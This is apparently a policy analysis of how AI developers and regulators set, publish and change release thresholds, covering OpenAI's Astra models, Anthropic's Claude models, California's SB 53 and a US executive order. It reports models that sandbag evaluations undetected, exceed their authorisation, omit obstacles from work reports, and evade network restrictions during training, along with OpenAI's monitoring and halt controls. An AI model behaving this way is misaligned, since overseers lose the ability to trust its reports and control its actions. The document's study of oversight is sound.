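| Chemical | No | 69% | 11%, below the cut-off | 11%, above the cut-off |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7%, below the cut-off | 2.6%, below the cut-off |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23%, above the cut-off | 21%, above the cut-off |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8%, below the cut-off | Not measured |

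Only the radiological result met the whole rule. The developer then added training data aimed at the problem and updated its content filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the changed model no longer exceeded the thresholds when they tested it again, but the paper's main text gives no scores for the retest.

The results also show why "expert-level instructions" would be a poor threshold. The model met that criterion for all four types of weapon, but for three of them its help didn't make people's plans materially better under the researchers' rule.

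Nobody carried out the plans, so their chances of success are only expert estimates. The crossover comparison is also flawed, because the crossover group had a second day as well as the model, and no group revised its plans without the model. Some of the group's improvement may have come from the extra time. This error would at least make the model look more dangerous than it is.

A more serious concern is that the rule requires researchers to prove uplift rather than rule it out. Suppose the model improves plans by ten points on some measure, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers correct for 40 comparisons. With these group sizes, the test of help from scratch would detect the improvement only about a third of the time. A finding of "no material uplift" for biology therefore doesn't mean that the study ruled out material uplift. For a release decision, a safer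 rule would require the upper end of the interval to be below ten points.

### Three decisions in September 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI made three notable release decisions in the same month. None depended on a published score.

| Model | Published criterion | Published result | What the developer had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-2 in words | Scores on automated tests, with no cut-off | Whether its help with novel weapons was significant enough |
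| GPT-6 Astra | Critical cybersecurity capability in words | Scores on hacking tests, with no cut-off | Whether it was Critical, and whether its safeguards were sufficient |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | A "bar" for staying within its authorisation and reporting honestly | Worse than its predecessor, with no scores | How much worse was too much |

#### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. The company's policy does not specify a test or score that would determine whether a model has reached CB-2.

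Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 much less able to help with novel weapons than the model it was compared with, although the two scored about the same on three automated tests. Anthropic must have used something other than those scores to distinguish the models, so a reader can't reconstruct the decision from the scores alone.

Anthropic often decides whether to release a model by comparing it with an earlier one. In May 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and in July it compared Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 in a similar way. This approach is reasonable when the earlier model was thoroughly assessed and is clearly stronger. But readers then have to find the earlier assessment to learn why the new model is acceptable, and the approach doesn't work when the new model is the strongest in the area of concern.

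Opus 5.5 also has broader filters than Opus 5, although Anthropic didn't place it at CB-2. The website gentic.news reports that Anthropic made a similar decision for Claude Mythos 5, applying protections for both thresholds after finding that the model met only CB-1. Adding protections early is sensible, but it means outsiders can no longer use the threshold to predict when protections will start.

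#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI changed its description of GPT-6 Astra over four weeks. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, based on a few days of internal test results and on expert assessments. By 18 August, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model in cybersecurity, and it released the model two days later.

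The criterion comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company uses for these decisions. A model reaches Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI also publishes the consequences of reaching each level. A model at the lower level, High, needs sufficient safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

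Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, two tests of hacking ability, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI hasn't published a cut-off score for either test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra meets the threshold but doesn't identify which result resolved the company's doubt.

The change of label may have made little practical difference, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitored all of Astra's work with tools from 7 August, and that many workloads were still on hold later that month.

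It was harder to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient for release, and the evidence was mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra resisted attempts to get round its refusals much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but was harder to monitor. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. This makes low scores less reliable as evidence that a model is below a threshold.

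Tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions also gave conflicting results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra never went beyond the authorised target in a new test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Such an attack reaches a target through software that the target relies on. The Next Web (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol.

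These results can both be right. The institute tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and a more skilled model is also more likely to complete an attack it attempts. But the model would meet a release criterion such as "goes beyond its authorisation less often than its predecessor" on one test and fail it on the other, so the developer has to name the test as well as the standard.

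Readers also need to know which version of a test a developer used, because comparing a model with a later one requires scores from the same version. OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's system card on 22 September explaining that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and had put Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix.

#### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what work it had done (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

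Mint describes the failures in more detail. The model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described the decision as a trade-off between safety and other qualities.

OpenAI deserves credit for holding the model back and for giving reasons. It could legally have published much less under SB 53. However, neither Jain's quoted comments nor these news reports include a score or a pass mark.

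The missing pass mark became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers a test of "blocker deception", which is when a model hides or misrepresents obstacles that stop it from finishing a task. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

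GPT-6.1 had also failed partly because of how it reported its work. GPT-6.2 may have been much better than GPT-6.1 and only slightly worse than GPT-6, in which case releasing it could be consistent with not releasing GPT-6.1. But OpenAI could also have lowered its standard. Outsiders can't tell which happened without scores for all three models on the same test. If OpenAI had promised that each new model would be at least as honest as the last one it released, GPT-6.2 would apparently not have qualified for release.

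Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argues that a private company shouldn't be responsible for release decisions. If OpenAI published a pass mark, it would still make the decision, but outsiders could see when it had changed its standard.

### OpenAI's gates from training to release

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes three stages in a model's path to release: research in isolated environments, internal use by employees, and release to outsiders. A model must pass a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

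日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the post, lists the main checks.

| Step | Main checks | Known pass mark for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Training and research | No live internet access, monitoring of all the model's output, and repeated attempts by OpenAI's strongest models to break out | None |
| From research to internal use | Tests of alignment and of how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour, including replays of real coding tasks; misuse filters like those for the public | None |
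| From internal use to release | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, a review of alerts from internal use, and outside testing for the most capable models | None |

The check before internal use is important because employees can give the model access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Astra's safety overview calls OpenAI's alignment evaluation at this point "blocking", meaning that a model can't proceed if it fails, but doesn't define failure.

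The internal stage can also reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks whose limited internal use exposed new kinds of failure. OpenAI paused access and used what it learned to build new evaluations. This is a good argument for letting a developer stop a model that has passed every test.

OpenAI publishes some precise numbers, but they concern how quickly it can react. Its "Control Room" system should stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Help Net Security reports two other limits from August. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern, and its teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

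Outsiders can check those limits against a real incident. On 20 September an OpenAI model in training got round its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for about two and a half hours. OpenAI met its target for alerts but apparently missed its target for pausing, if that rule covered this model. Outsiders couldn't check its alignment gates in the same way.

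The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's safety-case guidelines of September 2026 propose "blocking thresholds" for how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but it gives no figures. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had set a threshold, publishing it would help readers judge how close GPT-6.2 Astra came to it.

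OpenAI's leaders later proposed common capability limits for the whole industry, based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its model passed a limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity figures come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Outsiders also couldn't check whether a model had passed a limit based on these figures, however exact the limit looked. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are also hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

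Setting a pass mark for alignment is difficult. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A 5% failure rate in a test therefore doesn't mean a 5% failure rate in real use. But models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI could at least set a pass mark relative to an earlier model.

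Outsiders may soon know more about these tests. OpenAI has agreed to let Transluce, an independent evaluator, look for gaps in its alignment evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce could help readers by reporting whether OpenAI wrote down a pass mark before each test.

### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

In OpenAI's August statement about Astra and Anthropic's 2025 decision on Opus 4, the developer treated a model as dangerous without proof that it was. This is sensible when safeguards cost much less than the harm they might prevent. Suppose that unnecessary safeguards would cost a developer $20 million, while releasing a dangerous model without them would cause $2 billion of damage. If the safeguards would prevent all of that damage, they are worthwhile whenever the chance p that the model is dangerous satisfies

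p × $2 billion > $20 million

so p only has to be above 1%.

Precaution becomes more important when tests saturate. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous and that every dangerous model scores above 80% on a virology test. If only 10% of harmless models also score above 80%, a high score raises the chance that a model is dangerous to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 53%

If models improve until 90% of the harmless ones pass 80% too, the same score gives

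0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 11%

The developer then learns almost nothing new from the test. It can look for a harder one, but it can't rule out the danger until it has one.

Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees when it placed Claude Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold. The model had achieved a 427-fold speed-up on one research task, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with the release but thought that Anthropic's process was "breaking down". Both views are reasonable, because a method can lead to the correct decision for one model and not work for the next.

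Almost no evidence could prove a "cannot rule out" statement wrong. A developer might use the phrase whether it thinks the chance of danger is 2% or 60%. It might also apply the phrase to one model and not to another with similar results, and outsiders couldn't show that it had been inconsistent. The assessment can also change without a new score. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one such change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

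Developers could keep the precaution and make it easier to check by publishing what result would rule out the capability. Anthropic came close to this in 2025 with its cut-off of 2.8, though it should have required the whole interval to be below that figure. For a test with a cut-off of 80%, a developer might promise to apply stronger safeguards unless the upper end of the interval is below 70%. Once most models score above 95%, the developer would have to keep those safeguards until it had a test hard enough to justify removing them.

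## Changing, waiving and disputing published criteria

A published criterion binds a developer only as far as the rules for amending it do. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards for any model that scores 80% on an evaluation. If it can raise that cut-off at any time without telling anyone, the criterion only describes its current plans.

A company can also waive a criterion for one model without changing the text, or interpret the text so that the criterion doesn't apply. Outsiders can see an amendment by comparing the old and new versions, but a waiver or a convenient interpretation may leave no trace.

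### What SB 53 requires when a framework changes

California lets a large developer change its safety framework at any time. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No state body has to approve the change, and the law sets no standard for the justification. The law also doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Raising a cut-off from 80% to 85% would surely count, but a company could argue that a new footnote on how it counts attempts is only a clarification.

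The 30 days run from the change, so the public may learn of it after the release it affected. Suppose a model scores 84% on 1 March. On 3 March, the developer raises its cut-off for stronger safeguards from 80% to 85%. It releases the model without those safeguards the next day and publishes the new framework on 2 April. For about four weeks after the release, the published framework would still show the old cut-off.

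The developer would still be taking a legal risk. The Attorney General could argue that the old cut-off applied until the company published the new one. The transparency report, due by release day, would also have to avoid misleading readers about the result. No known ruling settles the point. California could remove the doubt by making changes take effect only on publication, and only for models the developer hasn't tested yet.

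SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to every frontier developer. For a large developer, it also covers statements about how the company implements and complies with its own framework. The ban exempts only statements that were both reasonable and made in good faith, so it still covers a sincere but careless claim.

The good-faith exception applies only to statements. SB 53 separately penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, and that penalty has no such exception. A company that honestly misread its own rule might therefore escape a penalty for claiming compliance but still owe one for breaking the rule.

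Outsiders will seldom have evidence of either violation, so the law protects some of the people who do. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added whistleblower rules to the state's Labor Code for employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The developer can't retaliate, or use a contract to prevent the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

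These protections would cover a safety engineer who knew that the company had moved a threshold to suit a result, but not a contractor or salesperson who knew the same thing. Other laws might help those workers.

### Two clauses about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their frameworks to allow for less careful competitors, in different ways.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, let the company deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements".

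The framework itself attaches conditions. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. It can then lower the safeguards it requires for that type of capability only if:

- it judges that this "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm"
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment
- its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim

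OpenAI reasons that a rival's unsafe release raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

One problem is that OpenAI could lower its safeguards to just above those of its least careful rival. If its filters stop 95% of test attacks and a rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stop only 61% and still be more protective. The risk condition should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI itself assesses whether that condition is met. Small increases in risk also add up. If five developers each raised the risk of an attack by 4%, each might call its own increase negligible, although together they would have raised the risk by about a fifth.

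OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. It could arguably accept weaker safeguards on this ground without invoking the adjustment clause, and so without any public acknowledgement. OpenAI isn't known to have announced an adjustment under the clause.

Anthropic made a larger change. It had previously committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its safety measures, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model needed stronger security than the company had, and resume once that security was in place. That version already said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold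 without equivalent ones, but it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

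| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rule | Deploy only if risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Pause if safeguards can't keep up |
| New rule | May lower safeguards after a rival's unsafe release | No pause without a significant lead |
| What triggers the exception | A confirmed release by another developer | Anthropic's position in the race |
| Minimum that remains | More protective than the rival | A "strong argument" on safety, which Anthropic expects to make but doesn't guarantee |
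| Check on its use | Public acknowledgement | Risk reports, with approval by the board and trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |

The newsletter Transformer headlined its report on Anthropic's change "The end of voluntary pauses". The main objection is that a pause matters most when several companies are close together and under pressure to hurry. If three developers are within a few months of each other, none has a significant lead, so none would have to pause under a rule like Anthropic's, even if all three thought the danger was severe. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only after a specific release by a rival and leaves a minimum in place.

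Anthropic's argument has some merit, because one company's pause might achieve little if its competitors carried on. A pledge that a company no longer intends to keep also misleads people who rely on it, and announcing the change is better than quietly breaking the pledge. But Anthropic could have kept the pause for only the most extreme results. Version 3.4 of the policy still doesn't guarantee a pause.

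OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* has no adjustment clause. OpenAI has little need for one, because it promises only "appropriate safety mitigations" in the framework and sets no specific level that it would have to lower.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which it did as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own framework required at that level. The case could have become the first test of SB 53, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

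The missing safeguards were against misalignment and should catch a model that deceives its developers or hides what it can do. OpenAI answered that a model needs them only if it is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the report it published with the model.

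Four passages in the Preparedness Framework bear on the dispute.

| Passage | Wording | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity | Requires misalignment safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment", without mentioning autonomy | The Midas Project |
| Risks of High cybersecurity | A model could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI |
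| Response to long-range autonomy | A model that is High in any tracked category needs a "misalignment" safeguards report | Either side, since the rule appears under autonomy but doesn't repeat that condition |
| Ways to show that misalignment safeguards are sufficient | One is to show "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | The Midas Project, on balance |

The last passage is the strongest evidence against OpenAI's reading. If models without autonomy were exempt from the safeguards, the framework wouldn't need to list lack of autonomy as a way to satisfy them. The more natural reading is that OpenAI had to argue that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy and support this with evidence in a safeguards report. OpenAI's reading is still possible, because the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the same row as the disputed requirement.

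OpenAI's evidence on autonomy was also indirect, consisting of stand-in tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI assumed that the model had dangerous cyber skills because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't properly measure it.

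Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

If OpenAI's interpretation was right, its note in the report only explained an existing rule. If the critics were right, the note in effect amended the rule, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

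The dispute has no known legal outcome. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it complied with the law, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards in place for internal use. The attack shows why such safeguards matter, but not what the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex.

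To win a case, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that OpenAI's reading was wrong. Courts often read unclear wording in a contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to be more generous to a defendant facing a penalty. OpenAI might also argue that its statements about compliance were reasonable and made in good faith, which is much easier when the text supports two readings.

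OpenAI could have avoided most of this argument by adding one clause to say that the safeguards apply to every model that is High in cybersecurity, "whether or not it has long-range autonomy", or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. Either version would have let an outsider check the release.

### OpenAI's rules after Hugging Face

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes this to models approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). But in its announcement, OpenAI named the attack as one of two developments that had made the work more urgent, along with the early evidence about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability.

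Before the attack, OpenAI hadn't monitored every training run and every use of a model with tools. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also isolates risky work from the internet so that one compromised program can't by itself open a path to it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that by November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses with tools.

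It is harder to tell whether OpenAI followed its existing framework in the meantime. For a Critical model, the April 2025 text requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August, it paused many Astra workloads but continued others under stricter controls. On 28 August, it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It classified Astra as Critical four days later.

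OpenAI can plausibly argue that it didn't yet know in August that Astra was Critical, and that its new requirements were the missing standard. However, the framework requires OpenAI only to specify the standard, not to publish it, so a halt can end when the company finishes an internal document. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published the rewritten framework.

The new monitoring rules have a weaker legal status than framework commitments because OpenAI announced them in blog posts, not in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it wrote for SB 53. If OpenAI quietly stopped monitoring some of its training, it might not be violating the framework. It could still be liable if it kept claiming to monitor everything.

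### A call for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an answer to the problem behind both companies' clauses about rivals. In his essay "Perplexity and Intelligence", he asked AI developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone". His example of a milestone is a successor to the current tools that monitor a model's written reasoning.

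Pachocki gave no numerical limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, notes that he also gave no starting date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

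The essay does contain numbers for OpenAI's own models. They are log-perplexities, which are calculated as

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i)

where N is the number of pieces of text in the test and p(i) is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower L means better predictions. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) gives a typical probability for the right answer. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) lists the figures in the first two columns.

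| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right next piece |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to solve open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where OpenAI expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki doesn't propose a first limit somewhere above 0.70, though a reader could guess that it might fall there. Because perplexity doesn't measure improvements from step-by-step reasoning, a developer could stop at an agreed limit of 0.71 and keep making the model more powerful by other means.

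Perplexity still has advantages over the compute thresholds in current laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes a METR commentator, Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to compute alone, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity captures at least some of that progress.

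Sam Altman backed the proposal and linked it to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the proposal.

If every leading developer agreed to a common limit, OpenAI and Anthropic would have less reason to loosen their rules because of a rival. But if any company could leave at a day's notice, each would still worry that another was about to leave. The agreement would have to state who can raise the limit, what evidence they need, and how long a departing company must wait before crossing it.

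### Does liability make promises vaguer?

SB 53's penalties give lawyers a reason to remove exact promises, even minor ones, from a framework. Anthropic missed a testing deadline by three days under its first policy. The same delay now could be a violation, whereas a promise to test "regularly" would not carry that risk.

Several events fit this explanation. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because the Preparedness Framework listed a specific safeguard. Three months later, OpenAI published the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for legal purposes. It describes serious cyber capability in nearly the same words as the Preparedness Framework, but refers to "appropriate" safeguards instead of listing the required ones. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect. xAI removed both of its numerical limits in June 2026.

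The timing doesn't prove that liability was the cause. Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in October 2024, and OpenAI added its adjustment clause in April 2025, both before SB 53 became law. xAI repeated its numerical limits in December 2025, after the law was signed, and Anthropic made its AI research threshold more precise in April and July 2026, while the law was in force. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small for these companies, although an official finding that one had broken its safety promises could hurt it far more by damaging its reputation and losing it contracts.

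OpenAI's more exact promises are now outside the document that California can most clearly enforce, though OpenAI has an innocent explanation for having two documents. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and the newer document an explanation of how it meets specific legal duties. A text written for both California and the EU is also likely to be more general.

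Liability probably affects where companies put their exact promises more than whether they make any. A better test would compare frameworks from before and after SB 53, and include developers too small to be covered by its framework rules. If frameworks became vaguer only at the large companies, the law would be a likely cause.

Legislators could reduce the incentive to keep criteria vague without dropping the penalties for breaching them. They could require every company to name its tests, cut-offs and decision-makers in its framework, so that it couldn't escape liability by leaving them out. They could also exempt minor breaches, such as testing three days late, if the company promptly reports and corrects them. Companies would then have less reason to avoid exact deadlines, but could still be fined for hiding a failed test.

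### How to audit a change

A reader can check most amendments in an afternoon, using the old and new frameworks and the system cards from around the same time.

1. **Compare the full texts.** A company's change log lists what the company thinks is important, so it is safer to run both versions through a program that marks every difference. Deleted sentences matter as much as new ones. The reader should also check whether a missing promise has moved to another document, and whether breaking it there would have the same consequences.
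2. **Date the change against the tests.** The useful dates are when the developer tested the model, changed the rule, published the change and released the model. A change made months before testing is much less suspicious than one made between a bad result and a release. If the system card gives no test dates, an auditor or regulator should ask for them.
3. **Read the justification.** It should explain what the company learned and why that calls for this particular change. If the company writes that a virology test had become too easy, the reader should expect a harder test to replace it, not just a higher cut-off. A justification based on competition should name the rival's action and estimate the added risk.
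4. **Look for a lowered requirement.** Some are obvious, such as a cut-off that rises from 80% to 85%, or "will" that becomes "may". Others are in the definitions. If OpenAI moved the baseline for its biological threshold from 2021 to 2026, the rest of the sentence could stay the same, but a model would have to be far more dangerous to reach the threshold.

The simplest check for the last step is to apply both versions of the rule to the same model. The model in the invented March case scored 84%, so it needs stronger safeguards under the old rule but not under the new one. The developer should have to explain why a model that was too risky without those safeguards on 1 March was acceptable three days later.

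## When the government keeps its threshold secret

The United States government hasn't published any version of the threshold that determines which models are "covered frontier models" under Executive Order 14409, and so which ones officials want to examine early. People outside the government therefore can't compare old and new versions of the threshold. The White House also refuses to publish the framework that explains how the examination works.

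The government has a better reason for secrecy than a company does, because a developer doesn't already know what is in the government's test. This is a reason to hide the test, but not to hide a general description of the models covered, the review procedure, or the rules for choosing who gets early access.

### What section 3 of the order sets up

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to do two things.

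First, they had to create "a classified benchmarking process" to assess the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold for a covered frontier model. The NSA's Director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding that a particular model has reached it. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, reads it as the decision about a particular model.

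The order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't expressly classify the threshold, so officials could have described the threshold in public and kept the tests secret. The order also mentions only cyber capabilities. As worded, it wouldn't cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Second, the departments had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

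- ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release. A developer that planned to give a model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November might give the government access on 1 September, two months before the public release.

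Section 3(c) states that section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But the government kept its powers under other laws, and it used one of them ten days later.

### From the June shutdown to the August briefing

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sent Anthropic a directive about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and suspended access to both models worldwide. This is one side's account, from the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit against the government. According to the complaint, nobody had used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model before.

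The government then let a limited group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, without naming them or explaining how it chose them. BIS lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

In late June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to partners vetted by the government. Protect Democracy's complaint alleges that OpenAI negotiated this limit in a private agreement, but only "on information and belief", meaning that the group can't confirm it first-hand. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed the same day as the complaint, cites a CNBC report of 26 June that OpenAI acted at the government's request. Both episodes happened before the voluntary framework was ready.

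Sources give different dates for the framework's completion, mostly because some of them use the date when officials announced it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 July | The date on the framework document |
| 1 August | The order's 60-day deadline |
| 3 August | An unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete |
| 4 August | Officials briefed selected companies and told them the White House wouldn't publish it |

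Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework met the deadline but that officials wouldn't disclose who had seen it. An official quoted on 3 August didn't claim that the framework was classified, but said that "just because things are unclassified" the government wasn't going to "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get details. Semafor reported that officials also told the companies about plans for a public event later that month to promote the framework.

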